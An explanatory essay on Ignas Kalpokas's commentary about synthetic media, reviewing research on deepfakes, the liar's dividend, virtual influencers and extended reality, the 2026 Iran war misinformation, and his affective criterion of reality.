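# Ignas Kalpokas on synthetic media and shared reality

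## Who Kalpokas is and why he says media now make reality

Ignas Kalpokas is a Lithuanian scholar of media and politics. He writes about how digital technology changes political life, and especially how people come to accept things as true. In November 2020 he published *Problematising reality*, a short commentary on synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound, video or whole environments that AI tools generate. He argues that such media make reality less stable and more personal, so people have less of a world in common. He also proposes a new test of what is real, by which a thing is real to a person in proportion to how strongly it affects them.

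Kalpokas received his doctorate from the University of Nottingham in 2015. The staff record of Vytautas Magnus University, in Kaunas, lists him as an associate professor from 2019, and in 2020 he also held a post at LCC International University in Klaipėda. His training is in political theory, and in 2020, at least, he drew more on philosophers than on surveys. In the author's note to *Joy to the World* (2020), an article on the satisfactions of post-truth, he lists his interests as political communication, the algorithmic governance of politics, and the tension in democracies between the people's power to found a political order and the institutions that already exist.

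These are the writings that bear on the commentary:

- 2019: *A Political Theory of Post-Truth*, the book with his account of why untrue stories appeal.
- 2020: an article on digital technology and the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, from which he takes the idea of measuring reality by effect.
- 2020: *Problematising reality*, online in November and then in the 2021 volume of the journal *SN Social Sciences*.
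- 2022: a book on deepfakes (AI-made video, images or audio that show a person doing or saying something that never happened, or a person who does not exist). In it Kalpokas and Julija Kalpokienė set creative uses in film, advertising and painting beside the usual threats.
- February 2024: *Technology as a Threat or a Solution?*, with Vaiva Šalaševičiūtė and Monika Lipskė, on why automatic detection and removal will not solve the problem of harmful synthetic content. The definition of synthetic media given above comes from this article.
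- 2024: *Post-truth and information warfare in their technological context*, where he predicts "epistemic confusion", a growing inability to tell reality from fiction.
- 2025: *Societies at an AI Crossroads*, a second book with Kalpokienė, against the idea that the course of AI is inevitable.
- 2026: *Ways That We Are Wrong*, with Ainius Lašas and Arvydas Grišinas, which takes a cooler view of post-truth. Kalpokas's affiliation on this paper is Kaunas University of Technology.

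*Problematising reality* is eleven pages long, and the journal labels it a commentary. Kalpokas ran no study and reports no data. He calls his perspective "tentatively affirmative" of rethinking what counts as real, and he titles the last part "In lieu of conclusions". It would be unfair to judge the piece as an empirical paper, but its sourcing still matters because several of its factual claims about products and audiences come from writers close to the industry. The part on virtual influencers (computer-generated characters with social media followings) cites only journalism, trade magazines and business writing, including an investor's blog post on the case for investing in one. The argument depends mostly on the theoretical opening, which draws mainly on academic work, some of it Kalpokas's own.

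### From describing the world to hosting it

Kalpokas writes that media used to play "a somewhat supplementary role". Newspapers and broadcasters conveyed and explained, more or less accurately, a world that existed apart from them. Now, he says, media host and create the world they claim only to represent.

He uses the theory of mediatisation to get from the one condition to the other. Mediatisation is the process by which media become part of how all other institutions and daily life work. He takes the core definition from the media scholar Stig Hjarvard, who holds that media have become integral to the operations of other institutions and have also gained enough authority of their own to make those institutions "submit to their logic". A simple case would be a political party that chooses its leader for how she comes across on television and times her speeches for the evening bulletin.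 He takes a broader claim from Nick Couldry and Andreas Hepp, who wrote *The Mediated Construction of Reality*. They argue that media continuously help construct the social world and so change its structure.

Both of these are claims about influence, but Kalpokas concludes from them that media no longer stand between the world and people's experience of it but increasingly generate that experience. Neither definition supports so strong a conclusion. The party in the example adapts to television, but television did not create the party, and Couldry and Hepp give media a role in the construction without making them its only source. Kalpokas asserts this step more than he argues for it, and his only reference for the strongest version, that media host and create the world, is an article he co-wrote in 2020 about students' "algorithmic selves" on social media.

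The claim is quite plausible on a narrower reading, though. Some social things, such as an online reputation, a trending topic or a friendship between two people who have never met, consist of little besides communication. They would largely disappear if the platform shut down, so hosting them comes close to creating them. Kalpokas seems to have them in mind when he writes that social occurrences which media can create and sustain "can and should be seen as sufficiently real". A flood or a hospital's budget would not disappear with the platform. In the abstract of the commentary, Kalpokas hedges on this point by writing that reality "(or, at least, the perception thereof)" grows less stable. A change in perception is much smaller than a change in reality, and he does not choose between them in his opening. He closes by proposing that something is real to a person to the extent that it affects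 them, which more or less removes the difference.

The claim about how things were before is also weaker than it looks. In 2020 Kalpokas grants that media have always helped to build communities and hold them together. By 2026 Kalpokas and colleagues concede much more, comparing today's platforms with the partisan press of earlier times and noting that for most of history people had only scarce and fragmentary information. In their account, only the excess of information remains new, since digital technology delivers more than anyone can process in an orderly way.

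### Why captivation pays

Hjarvard described media as "a realm of shared experience", which fits a town where everyone reads the same front page. Kalpokas argues instead that algorithms make reality differ from person to person. He draws on Couldry and Hepp, who observe that automated calculation now sorts people into groups based on the digital traces they leave. Megan Boler and Elizabeth Davis add that platform algorithms define the spaces in which people meet information and one another. What someone encounters therefore depends partly on a calculation about that person. Kalpokas calls this a delegation of agency. In his 2024 article on information warfare, he gives humans and algorithms more equal roles. Humans generate the data, algorithms use it to structure the flow of information, and together they construct political and social spaces.

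The economics come from Yves Citton's book *Mediarchy*. Attention is the scarcest resource, because nobody has enough of it for all the content on offer. Attention also attracts more attention. When someone clicks on a video, the platform treats the click as a sign of interest and ranks the video higher, so more people see it and some of them click, which raises its ranking again. Citton even calls looking a form of labour, because viewers, while enjoying themselves, raise the value of whatever they look at.

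Kalpokas infers from this that content providers will favour whatever holds an audience, and that captivation becomes more important than truthfulness. This is the best-argued part of the opening. Scarcity and ranking by popularity do give every producer, even an honest one, a reason to chase attention. But the loop promotes whatever attracts clicks, including reliable reporting if enough people want it. To conclude that captivation matters more than truth, Kalpokas also needs the premise that audiences mostly want something other than truth. He cites his 2019 book here and moves on, so the premise has to come from there.

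### Post-truth as a joint production

Post-truth is a contested name for a condition in which facts shape public opinion less than emotion, belief and narrative do. Oxford Dictionaries chose it as word of the year for 2016, as Vacura (2019) notes in *Emergence of the Post-truth Situation*, a survey of how scholars use the term. Harsin (2024), in *Post-Truth Politics and Epistemic Populism*, calls the dictionary definition highly problematic and instead defines post-truth as an anxiety, rooted to an important degree in distrust of institutions, that publicly accepted facts may become impossible.

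Kalpokas gives the audience an unusually active role in post-truth. In his 2019 book, audiences and communicators collude. Many other accounts treat the public as victims who passively believe politicians' lies, and Kalpokas criticises the journalist Matthew d'Ancona for linking post-truth to consumers' passivity in this way. In Kalpokas's account, a communicator offers a story about the world as people would like it to be, and they adopt it because believing it feels good. The story then counts as true among them because they want it to. Kalpokas calls the result a co-created fiction, meaning fiction in the literary sense, not simply falsehood. He calls claims that can mobilise an audience this way "affiliative truths". Large-scale data analysis makes the communicator's job easier by revealing what the target audience is like and showing in real time how well a claim is doing.

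Vacura reads the book as describing post-truth communication as a kind of signalling, in which displaying moral signs and affinities shared with the audience matters more than factual content. That would explain why corrections so often fail. A candidate who quotes a wildly wrong crime figure may mainly be showing supporters that he is as angry as they are, and correcting the figure does not address that anger.

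Kalpokas explains the collusion with a theory of pleasure. He borrows from Spinoza the idea that every being strives to persevere in its existence, and he connects this striving with a lack at the heart of existence that makes people pursue a fullness they never reach. Under mediatisation this lack takes a social form, because people who meet mostly in and through media have a social existence only if they leave an emotional impression on others. Stories that please and stir people therefore have an advantage before anyone asks whether they are accurate.

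This supplies the premise missing from the attention argument, but as a theory of motive. How often the pleasure of a story outweighs the wish to be right is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between a rumour about a minister and a medical diagnosis. Harsin's account also suggests a rival explanation, which would predict much the same clicks as Kalpokas's theory. Where people no longer trust institutions to vouch for facts, speakers have to perform trustworthiness afresh in every post and interview, and audiences start to judge them by style instead of institutional standing. Those audiences might still want the truth but have lost their usual way of deciding whom to believe.

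### From expectation to synthesis

Kalpokas then borrows the phrase "primacy of anticipation over content" from the political communication scholar Frank Marcinkowski and applies it to both sides of the collusion. Communicators anticipate what their audience expects and try to provide it, while the audience anticipates being satisfied. As a result, neither side is likely to put substance first, and whatever meets the expectation is good enough.

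Here Kalpokas extends the 2019 theory from political narratives to media content in general, but he gives no separate argument for doing so. He needs one because some mistaken beliefs are corrected much faster than others. A mistaken belief about a trade treaty has almost no consequences for a single voter, so a pleasing story about it can survive for years, whereas someone who is wrong about a used car finds out within the month.

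A second difficulty affects everything the commentary later says about manipulation. Collusion explains people who willingly take up a fiction, but someone who is fooled by a forged video hasn't agreed to anything. Kalpokas is concerned with both situations and does not separate them, although they call for different responses. Labels and detection tools, if they work, may help someone who has been fooled, but they do little for someone who prefers the fiction. His later work leans towards the willing case. In 2024, Kalpokas and colleagues described harmful synthetic content as a symptom of deeper cultural trends and warned that relying on automatic removal ignores those causes and gives still more power to the platforms.

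AI enters only at the end of this chain. A political story ordinarily needs some material to work on, such as a speech to quote out of context or a statistic to inflate, but synthetic media remove that need. A communicator who can have a realistic scene, person or place made to order can meet the audience's expectation even if nothing corresponding to it ever happened. In Kalpokas's terms, satisfaction no longer depends on reality in the conventional sense. He supports this last step with three examples, which take up the rest of the commentary: deepfakes as synthetic likenesses, virtual influencers as synthetic personalities, and virtual and augmented reality as synthetic environments.

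## Deepfakes: what happens to evidence and trust

*Problematising reality* argues that deepfakes erode trust through a series of steps, each depending on the one before. Software now does work that used to take a trained editor, so making a deepfake requires little skill. Kalpokas therefore expects a "dizzying excess" of fakes made by many people, rather than a few powerful manipulators. Viewers react to moving pictures and voices before they judge them, and may keep believing a video even when everything suggests it is forged. When they cannot tell which version of an event is real, they rely on what they already thought, on their partisan group or on influencers. Trust outside the group then falls, even in courts, where it becomes hard to establish whether video evidence is authentic.

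Kalpokas mentions three different harms of deepfakes but treats them as parts of one loss of stable reality. People may believe a fake. They may hear so much about fakes that they doubt everything, including genuine footage. And a wrongdoer may escape blame by calling genuine evidence a deepfake, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. But widespread doubt can reduce the first harm while worsening the third, since a public that doubted everything would be hard to fool with a forged video but easy to mislead with a guilty politician's denial.

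Kalpokas also expects changes that need no deception. Viewers could put themselves into films and games, shoppers could see clothes on an avatar of themselves, and advertisers could insert products chosen for each viewer into a film or news broadcast as it plays. He presents these as opportunities but worries that if everyone's version is different, people will end up in "personalised experience cocoons" and lose a common point of reference.

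### How the fakes are made

Kalpokas defines deepfakes by one technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two algorithms compete. The generator produces an image and the discriminator checks it for faults. When the discriminator finds one, the generator adjusts and tries again, until neither can improve further. The user supplies only example footage and computing power.

That definition was too narrow even in 2020. In one of the experiments Kalpokas cites, *Do (microtargeted) deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) used one model to turn text into speech and another to fit lip movements to the sound. They needed about 25 hours of video of a single politician. Most current image and video generators use diffusion models, which *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mentions alongside GANs. A diffusion model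 starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, leaving a picture that fits the user's written request.

The first step in Kalpokas's chain has held up very well. Fake videos of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran often came in eight-second pieces because that was the limit of Google's text-to-video model Veo 3, as PolitiFact (2025) explained. By March 2026, anyone with an internet connection could illustrate a false claim with Grok, Nano Banana or Sora 2, according to The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026). Copying a particular person has become easier too. Clark and Lewandowsky needed only a three-minute video of an actor for a 2024 experiment, which they describe in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026).

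### What viewers do with a fake

When Kalpokas wrote, few researchers had measured how deepfakes affect the people who watch them. He cites two experiments from 2020. In one, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British respondents an existing deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump a crude name. Each respondent was randomly assigned a four-second clip, a 26-second clip or the full video, which explains the trick, and was then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that. About 15 and 16 per cent of those who saw the short clips said yes, against 17 per cent of those who saw the full video, so the clips fooled no more people than the explained version did. But the clips left more people unsure, with about 35 and 37 per cent answering "I don't know", against 27.5 per cent for the full video.

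Vaccari and Chadwick also found that unsure people had less trust in news on social media, and Kalpokas takes from them the idea of "a climate of indeterminacy". By making people unsure, the clips lowered trust by only about 0.015 of a point on a four-point scale, and they had no direct effect on it. Because the researchers could not randomly assign anyone to be unsure, random assignment supports only the claim that the clips caused doubt, not that doubt lowered trust. Vaccari and Chadwick also concede that some people may have answered "I don't know" because they could not know what Obama says in private.

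In the Dutch experiment by Dobber and colleagues, 278 participants saw either five seconds of a genuine television interview with a prominent Christian Democrat or a deepfake version in which he jokes about the crucifixion. Those who saw the deepfake rated him 4.31 on a seven-point scale, against 4.62 in the other group, while ratings of his party did not differ significantly. Of the 84 people who found the deepfake somewhat unconvincing, only 12 suspected manipulation. But almost three-quarters of those who saw it had never heard of deepfakes, and such an audience would be hard to find now.

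Kalpokas uses this study to support the stronger claim that precisely targeted deepfakes can "considerably reduce" a politician's image among the people they target. The researchers had expected Christians in general to react more strongly than non-religious people, but the Christians did not. A larger gap (4.72 against 5.43) appeared only among the 24 very religious people who had voted for the party before. The p-value of .04 for that gap is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about .08. The same 24 people also differed in how they rated the party, but the results are only weak evidence that targeting works.

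The evidence was still thin four years later. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched five databases in April 2024 and kept 22 studies out of 2,004 papers. Only six compared deepfakes with other formats, such as plain text. In two of these, deepfakes were no better at planting false memories, in two they were no more credible, and in two they were more credible and more vivid. No study in the review followed viewers over a longer period. One study tested something close to the personal uses that interested Kalpokas: young women who saw their own face on a celebrity's body felt better about their looks.

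Barari, Lucas and Munger reached a similar conclusion in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025). According to the Washington University in St. Louis article *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, they ran two experiments with 5,724 respondents in autumn 2020 and found little evidence that deepfakes have a unique ability to fool voters.

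These findings mostly concern videos made before the current generators, and quality probably matters. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6 per cent of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 per cent for audio or video deepfakes and 25 per cent for a deepfake from a better, paid service. The effect on political attitudes was still modest, and one of the two stories had no effect on them.

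However, a fake can do damage even when viewers don't believe it. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. In the American video, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and in the Dutch one, the Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to give an anti-immigrant speech. Participants found both videos far less believable than genuine footage but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had previously supported them. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the reputations, though most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

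Clark and Lewandowsky found something similar when they asked people to judge guilt. In two of their three experiments, a fictional official, John Carter, appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5 per cent of people who watched the deepfake called him guilty because of the video. A general warning that deepfakes exist reduced this to 62.5 per cent, and a specific warning that this video was a deepfake reduced it to 47.1 per cent. In the other experiment, a vegan influencer seems to confess to eating meat, and the specific warning reduced the share from 87.5 to 56 per cent. Roughly half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. However, they had little other evidence, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have played along with the story because Carter is fictional.

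So the step about gut reactions in Kalpokas's argument needs rewording. He expected people to believe what they saw despite the signs of forgery. In these experiments, many people noticed or accepted that a video was fake, but it still affected their judgement.

### Doubt and the liar's dividend

Warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt genuine evidence. When participants in the bribery experiment watched a real recording of the confession, the general warning made them less sure of Carter's guilt, but not more likely to call the video a deepfake. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled the real recording as a deepfake, the share who called Carter guilty because of the recording fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. The same false label had much less effect in the influencer experiment, where the corresponding share fell from 83.3 to 78.9 per cent.

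Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans to find out whether politicians can benefit from such doubt. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The experiments used four politicians, two from each party, who were no longer active. The researchers then showed some participants an invented denial. One kind of denial appealed to how hard it is in general to know what is true, and the other attacked the politician's opponents and tried to rally supporters.

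Both denials raised support for the politician when used against written reports, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with no response. In the first experiment, they reduced the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. The denial that appealed to uncertainty also gained more support than an apology. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain. The denials failed against video except in November 2022, when the one that attacked opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. General trust in the media did not fall.

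The liar's dividend exists, but these results are awkward for Kalpokas because it was largest for written reports, which anyone could forge long before AI, and smallest for video, the medium he worries about. Video may be becoming easier to deny, though. Between the two experiments that used video, in February 2021 and November 2022, the share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, and the only denial that worked against video came in the later experiment. The recent midterm elections or a different mix of participants could also explain that result, and no one knows how the experiment would turn out now that people can make a realistic video by typing a sentence.

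Accusations can make people doubt a genuine video even if no politician gains support from them. In *It's nothing but a deepfake!* (2023), Hameleers and Marquart tested what happens when someone calls an authentic political speech misinformation or disinformation. Among the 788 people who completed the second wave, the accusation made the video less credible for three days but did not change opinions on policy. Participants found the accusation of disinformation less credible than the milder accusation of misinformation.

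There is also some evidence that people rely on partisanship when judging whether a video is real. In a later task in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, participants often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. But partisanship isn't the whole explanation, because the denials that Schiff and colleagues tested worked broadly across partisan groups.

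### The war on Iran

The experiments show people one or two videos at a time, but fakes arrived in bulk during the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Copeland reported in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge* that BBC Verify had found AI videos and fabricated satellite pictures with hundreds of millions of views in total, many from creators who earned money from the traffic. The news agency UNB reported that one false video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts.

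Kalpokas was right about the excess but only partly right that many people would share power over fakes, because governments were among the most important users. The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026) reports that accounts linked to the Iranian government shared an AI video of a burning tower in Bahrain. The state-run *Tehran Times* posted a fake satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, and the post drew almost a million views. AAP FactCheck's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) traced the image to a Google Maps picture of an American naval base in Bahrain. Al Jazeera reported that two missiles had hit the base in Qatar, so the fake image depicted a real attack.

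The clearest case of people dismissing genuine evidence concerns a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran. An American attack killed more than a hundred girls there, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets published a genuine photograph of the destruction, social media users claimed that it came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. Some of them asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to check. For hours, Grok wrongly answered that the picture was old and called the media reports a hoax, according to RTVE's fact-checkers in the European Broadcasting Union's summary, *AI on the frontlines*. Grok also told users in several cases that the fake Tel Aviv video was real.

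Iranian opposition media and accounts in the diaspora also dismissed verified images of the casualties as AI-generated or recycled. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on technology at the human rights organisation WITNESS, told the Reuters Institute that they relied only on how the images looked, objecting, for example, that the lighting was too good or that a scene resembled a performance. These claims spread widely before investigators confirmed that the images were authentic.

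Fake images of the same attack also circulated. The Iranian embassy in Austria posted an AI image of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, identified a picture of wrapped bodies as fake because parts of it were duplicates. The embassy's fabricated image of an attack that had really killed children made it easier for others to doubt genuine images of it.

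Alimardani calls this the liar's dividend, but the term doesn't quite fit, because the opposition accounts that dismissed the images had not carried out the attack. Presumably they distrusted anything that helped the Iranian government, which is closer to Kalpokas's picture of audiences who choose the version they prefer than to a guilty politician's denial. The same thing had happened earlier with the war in Ukraine. Ching and colleagues mention a study of Twitter posts about that war in which the most common deepfake-related misinformation was the claim that real media were deepfakes. The Minab case shows how such dismissals work, but neither the fact-checkers nor the investigators measured how many people they convinced.

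The war also provides some evidence on Kalpokas's claims about courts. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that his investigators can quickly identify obvious fakes, but that the volume of false content slows them down. People who preserve images for possible trials can still prove that they are authentic, but the process is slower and more expensive because they must now show that a picture is not synthetic, as well as where and when someone took it.

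### Removal, labels and provenance

Kalpokas has since shifted his focus away from the threats. In their 2022 book, Kalpokas and Kalpokienė start from human susceptibility to manipulation and judge the effects of deepfakes against that background. In 2024, Kalpokas and colleagues listed toxic ideas of masculinity and the insecurities that accompany them among the cultural causes of harmful synthetic content. They distinguish disinformation, which exploits existing fears, from non-consensual pornography, which they regard as a new kind of harm.

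Pornographic deepfakes best illustrate their case against relying on automatic detection and removal. A platform can take down a video that a man made to humiliate his former partner, but he will still want to humiliate her. More removal also means platforms decide more often what everyone else may see. Removal is still worthwhile because the woman in the video needs it gone today, and cultural change won't come soon enough to help her. A label would help her even less, since the video can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

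For political fakes, there is a better case for labels, which leave the material up but identify it as fake. The bribery experiment suggests that an accurate, specific warning removes much of a deepfake's influence, though far from all of it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes an experiment in which a warning made a deepfake seem less reliable, whether or not participants thought its supposed witness was credible.

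Knowing what to label is difficult. Google's SynthID tool looks for a hidden watermark that Google's generators add to their output, and it identified both the schoolbag and the satellite image. But it cannot recognise fakes from generators that don't add this watermark, so a picture without one isn't necessarily genuine.

Under a standard called C2PA, cameras and editing software can attach a signed provenance record showing where an image came from and how someone has altered it. These records could protect genuine evidence, which labels on fakes cannot do. With such a record, it would have been much harder to dismiss a photograph from Minab over its lighting. Alimardani supports the idea but says it made no difference in this war, because most phones do not sign their pictures, most AI models do not embed the records and most platforms do not display them. If only some phones ever sign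 their pictures, people may also distrust genuine pictures from all the others.

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who deploys an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. A company that makes an advertisement will probably comply, but the people most likely to deceive probably will not. A disclosure rule would hardly have stopped the embassy that posted the schoolbag, even though Austria is in the EU.

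## Virtual influencers and virtual worlds: is a thing real because it moves us?

Most political deepfakes show people who exist. The second case in *Problematising reality* is virtual influencers, who are invented people, and the third is extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), where the whole place is invented. Kalpokas thinks these two make reality even less stable than deepfakes do, and all three cases lead to his proposal for a new test of what is real.

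### Characters made to order

The makers of a virtual influencer choose its age, voice and behaviour, whereas a brand that hires a human influencer has to accept hers, including her occasional bad behaviour. Kalpokas describes how these makers assemble a personality from market research, then use machine learning to follow what the target audience says online and keep adjusting the character. He infers that virtual influencers will affect audiences more strongly than human ones do.

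He also expects that software will eventually generate and adapt these characters with little human work, and he thinks it will then matter less and less whether an influencer is human. But he doubts that virtual influencers will develop persuasive power of their own in the short or medium term, though they could strengthen an existing misinformation campaign.

Kalpokas relies on two figures from the press. Virtual influencers get about three times as much engagement as human ones, according to a 2019 Forbes article by Heather Leighton. About 42 per cent of millennial and Generation Z social media users follow, or have followed, a virtual influencer without realising it, according to a 2020 HuffPost article by Cook.

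Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show that the difference between real and virtual no longer matters. Engagement usually means likes, comments and shares, and plenty of people will comment on a computer-generated teenager because she is odd. The 42 per cent figure shows that many young people didn't know what they were following. Kalpokas would need evidence of people who know an influencer is virtual and don't care.

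Much more research exists now. In *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers*, Lin, Fikry and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 1,676 research articles from 2017 to 2026 into topics, then interpreted the results. They found no "simple realism advantage". Humanlike characters get more engagement than cartoonish ones in some tourism advertising, but in other settings very humanlike characters seem uncanny to people.

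Comparisons with real people are mixed too. In some advertising studies, participants found virtual influencers more novel but rated human endorsers more favourably. Belanche, Casaló and Flavián (2024), whose study Lin and colleagues discuss, found no overall difference in people's willingness to adopt a recommendation, though usefulness mattered more with virtual influencers and identification mattered more with human ones. The review doesn't calculate an average effect, so virtual influencers could still have a small advantage or disadvantage overall. But it doesn't support the general superiority that Kalpokas expected.

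The findings about the senses are a bigger problem for Kalpokas. According to Lin and colleagues, people readily believe that a virtual influencer can see and hear but doubt that it can touch, smell or taste, and they become less willing to buy when a recommendation depends on those doubted senses. A virtual influencer is therefore poorly suited to promoting perfume. These audiences consider what kind of thing is making the claim, which he expected to become irrelevant.

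Disclosure also matters, but its effect varies. Humanlike virtual influencers can seem more trustworthy, but disclosing that a brand is paying removes that advantage. Brüns and Meißner (2024), also in the review, found that a brand seems less authentic when AI appears to have replaced the people who made its content. The effect is smaller if the brand presents AI as an assistant.

Kalpokas is more convincing when he borrows the idea that virtual influencers are at least "authentically fake", whereas humans on social media often pretend that a performance is their ordinary life. Lin and colleagues report consumer research that uses the same phrase. In that research, people accept an artificial character that entertains or informs them, but they may feel they have too little in common with it to buy what it recommends.

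A virtual influencer can probably also make people feel close to it. In *From anthropomorphism to prosocial intention*, Su, Pan and Duan (2026) surveyed 209 people familiar with virtual activists. Those who found the characters more humanlike felt closer to them, and those who felt closer reported a stronger intention to help environmental causes. "Humanlike" covered apparent morality, thought and emotion as well as looks, and Su and colleagues cite earlier evidence that looks alone persuade only weakly. But the survey cannot show whether the closeness or the intention came first, since people who already care about the environment may warm more quickly to a character who talks about it.

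### Places without a visible author

Virtual reality replaces what a headset wearer sees with a generated scene, while augmented reality adds generated material to the wearer's actual surroundings. Kalpokas says that extended reality works only if it produces two illusions: presence, in which the user stops noticing the technology, and plausibility, in which the scene responds personally to what the user does. For example, a virtual street starts to feel like a real place if a stranger steps aside when the user walks towards him.

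This fits virtual reality much better than augmented reality. Glasses that show an arrow at a street corner can be useful even to someone who always remembers that software drew the arrow.

The second part of his argument is that headsets can collect more biometric data (measurements of the body) than other media can, and a company could match these with a record of everything the user saw and heard. For example, if a headset registers that a user's gaze lingers on the sea and her pulse slows, the software could predict what will calm or excite her and rebuild the scene accordingly. Kalpokas worries that people may come to prefer such an environment to the physical one, which isn't adjusted to suit them.

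He also thinks that users forget that a virtual world has an author. A byline on a newspaper article or a cut between cameras in a film reminds the audience that someone made it. When a user turns her head inside a virtual reconstruction of a riot, the riot continues behind her. She may feel that she has witnessed it, although a designer decided where the police stood and who threw the first stone. Kalpokas also expects fake news to have more effect in extended reality than when broadcast or posted online, because people experience it more vividly.

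Kalpokas grants that the same power has kinder uses, and developers were already building virtual experiences meant to increase empathy. He also points out that abuse in a virtual world can do as much psychological harm as abuse outside it, which is one of the better reasons to take his criterion seriously.

### Headsets did not take over daily life

All of this depends on people wearing the devices. Kalpokas predicted that fast mobile networks and digital maps of the physical world would turn extended reality from an add-on into "the operating system of everyday life", an idea he took from a 2019 Forbes article. Six years later, extended reality hasn't taken on that role.

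The research firm Omdia counted 1.9 million headsets and display glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 38.7 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*. IDC, another research firm, counts differently and found slight overall growth in the second quarter, but its *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) attributes this to glasses. Shipments of mixed-reality headsets, which combine generated and actual surroundings, fell by 22.3 per cent, and those of purely virtual-reality devices by 37.6 per cent. Higher prices explain some of the decline, since Meta, the largest manufacturer, raised its headset prices in April to cover the cost of memory chips.

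Horizon Worlds, Meta's social virtual world, was the nearest thing the company had to the merger of virtual reality and social media that Kalpokas expected. In March 2026, Meta decided to remove it from its headsets and keep it only on phones, then partly reversed the decision within days, as reported by Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*. Meta still plans to launch a new headset in 2027, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta ends support for Quest 2 and Quest Pro*.

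Smart glasses are selling much better, but most of them do little of what worried Kalpokas. Ubrani (2026) reports in *Smart Glasses Surge* that manufacturers shipped about 2.25 million smart glasses without displays in the first quarter of 2026, 167 per cent more than a year earlier. Glasses without a display can't put anyone in a synthetic scene. Shipments of augmented-reality devices more than doubled in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026), but 60 per cent of them were viewers, which serve as private screens for watching media.

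Counterpoint Research also found that demand for virtual-reality headsets held up best among companies and governments. It expects more people to use the headsets to control robots remotely, which is not an escape from the physical world.

Kalpokas's concern about recording has held up better than his forecast of immersion, because glasses with cameras and microphones can record what a person sees and hears in ordinary life. Synthetic scenes have also reached mass audiences, but on ordinary screens such as phones. The fake videos of the war on Iran drew hundreds of millions of views without immersing viewers in a virtual world.

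### The affective criterion and its source in Spinoza

Kalpokas argues that people have always held false opinions, but that under modern conditions even people who misperceive basic physical features of the world can survive. He adds that synthetic objects and places are becoming more realistic, while people are losing track of where their experience comes from, or losing interest in the question, and have neither the time nor the motivation to find out. He therefore recommends an affective criterion of reality, under which a thing's reality to a person is "directly proportionate to the power of affect" it exerts on them.

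The recommendation doesn't follow from the observations. If people have stopped checking where their experiences come from, one could equally conclude that they need better ways to check.

The criterion also rests on a theory of what people are, which Kalpokas sets out in his article on Spinoza, *Towards an affective philosophy of the digital* (2021, online 2020). He argues that data, code and devices now shape so much of life that it no longer makes sense to put a self-contained human being at the centre. He describes humans as parts of "hybrid agglomerations", assemblages of people and technology joined by flows of affect.

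For example, a driver may turn left because a navigation app routed her that way using data from other drivers' phones, so the decision isn't hers alone. Kalpokas places both agency and existence in these flows. He adds that such assemblages are natural, since for Spinoza everything that exists belongs to a single substance, and people were always embedded in it. If existence lies in the flow of affect, it makes some sense to say that a thing exists more fully for the people it affects more.

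For Spinoza, affect is broader than emotion. In the definition Peters quotes in *Affective capitalism, higher education and the constitution of the social body*, it covers whatever increases or diminishes the body's power of acting, together with the idea of that change. Carbon monoxide in a bedroom drastically diminishes a sleeper's power of acting, although she feels nothing. The gas is very real to her if affect means any effect on her body, but not real at all if it means only what she feels or thinks. Kalpokas doesn't say which sense he means, but his cases all concern experience and decisions, which suggests the narrower one.

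The broader sense would bring Kalpokas close to an idea in Plato's *Sophist*, where a visitor from Elea suggests that anything is real if it has the power to affect something else or be affected by it. Unlike the visitor's test, though, the affective criterion can give different results for different people.

Spinoza did not use the strength of an impression to decide what is real, either. In the *Ethics* he observes that the sun looks about two hundred feet away, even to someone who has learned its true distance. He distinguishes the impression from the actual distance, whereas the affective criterion considers only the impression.

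### Two people, a forgery and a court record

The criterion is easier to examine in symbols:

R(x, i) = k × A(x, i)

R(x, i) is how real thing x is to person i, A(x, i) is how strongly x affects that person, and k is a positive constant that sets the scale. The notation is only shorthand for "directly proportionate". Kalpokas gives no formula, unit of affect or way to measure it.

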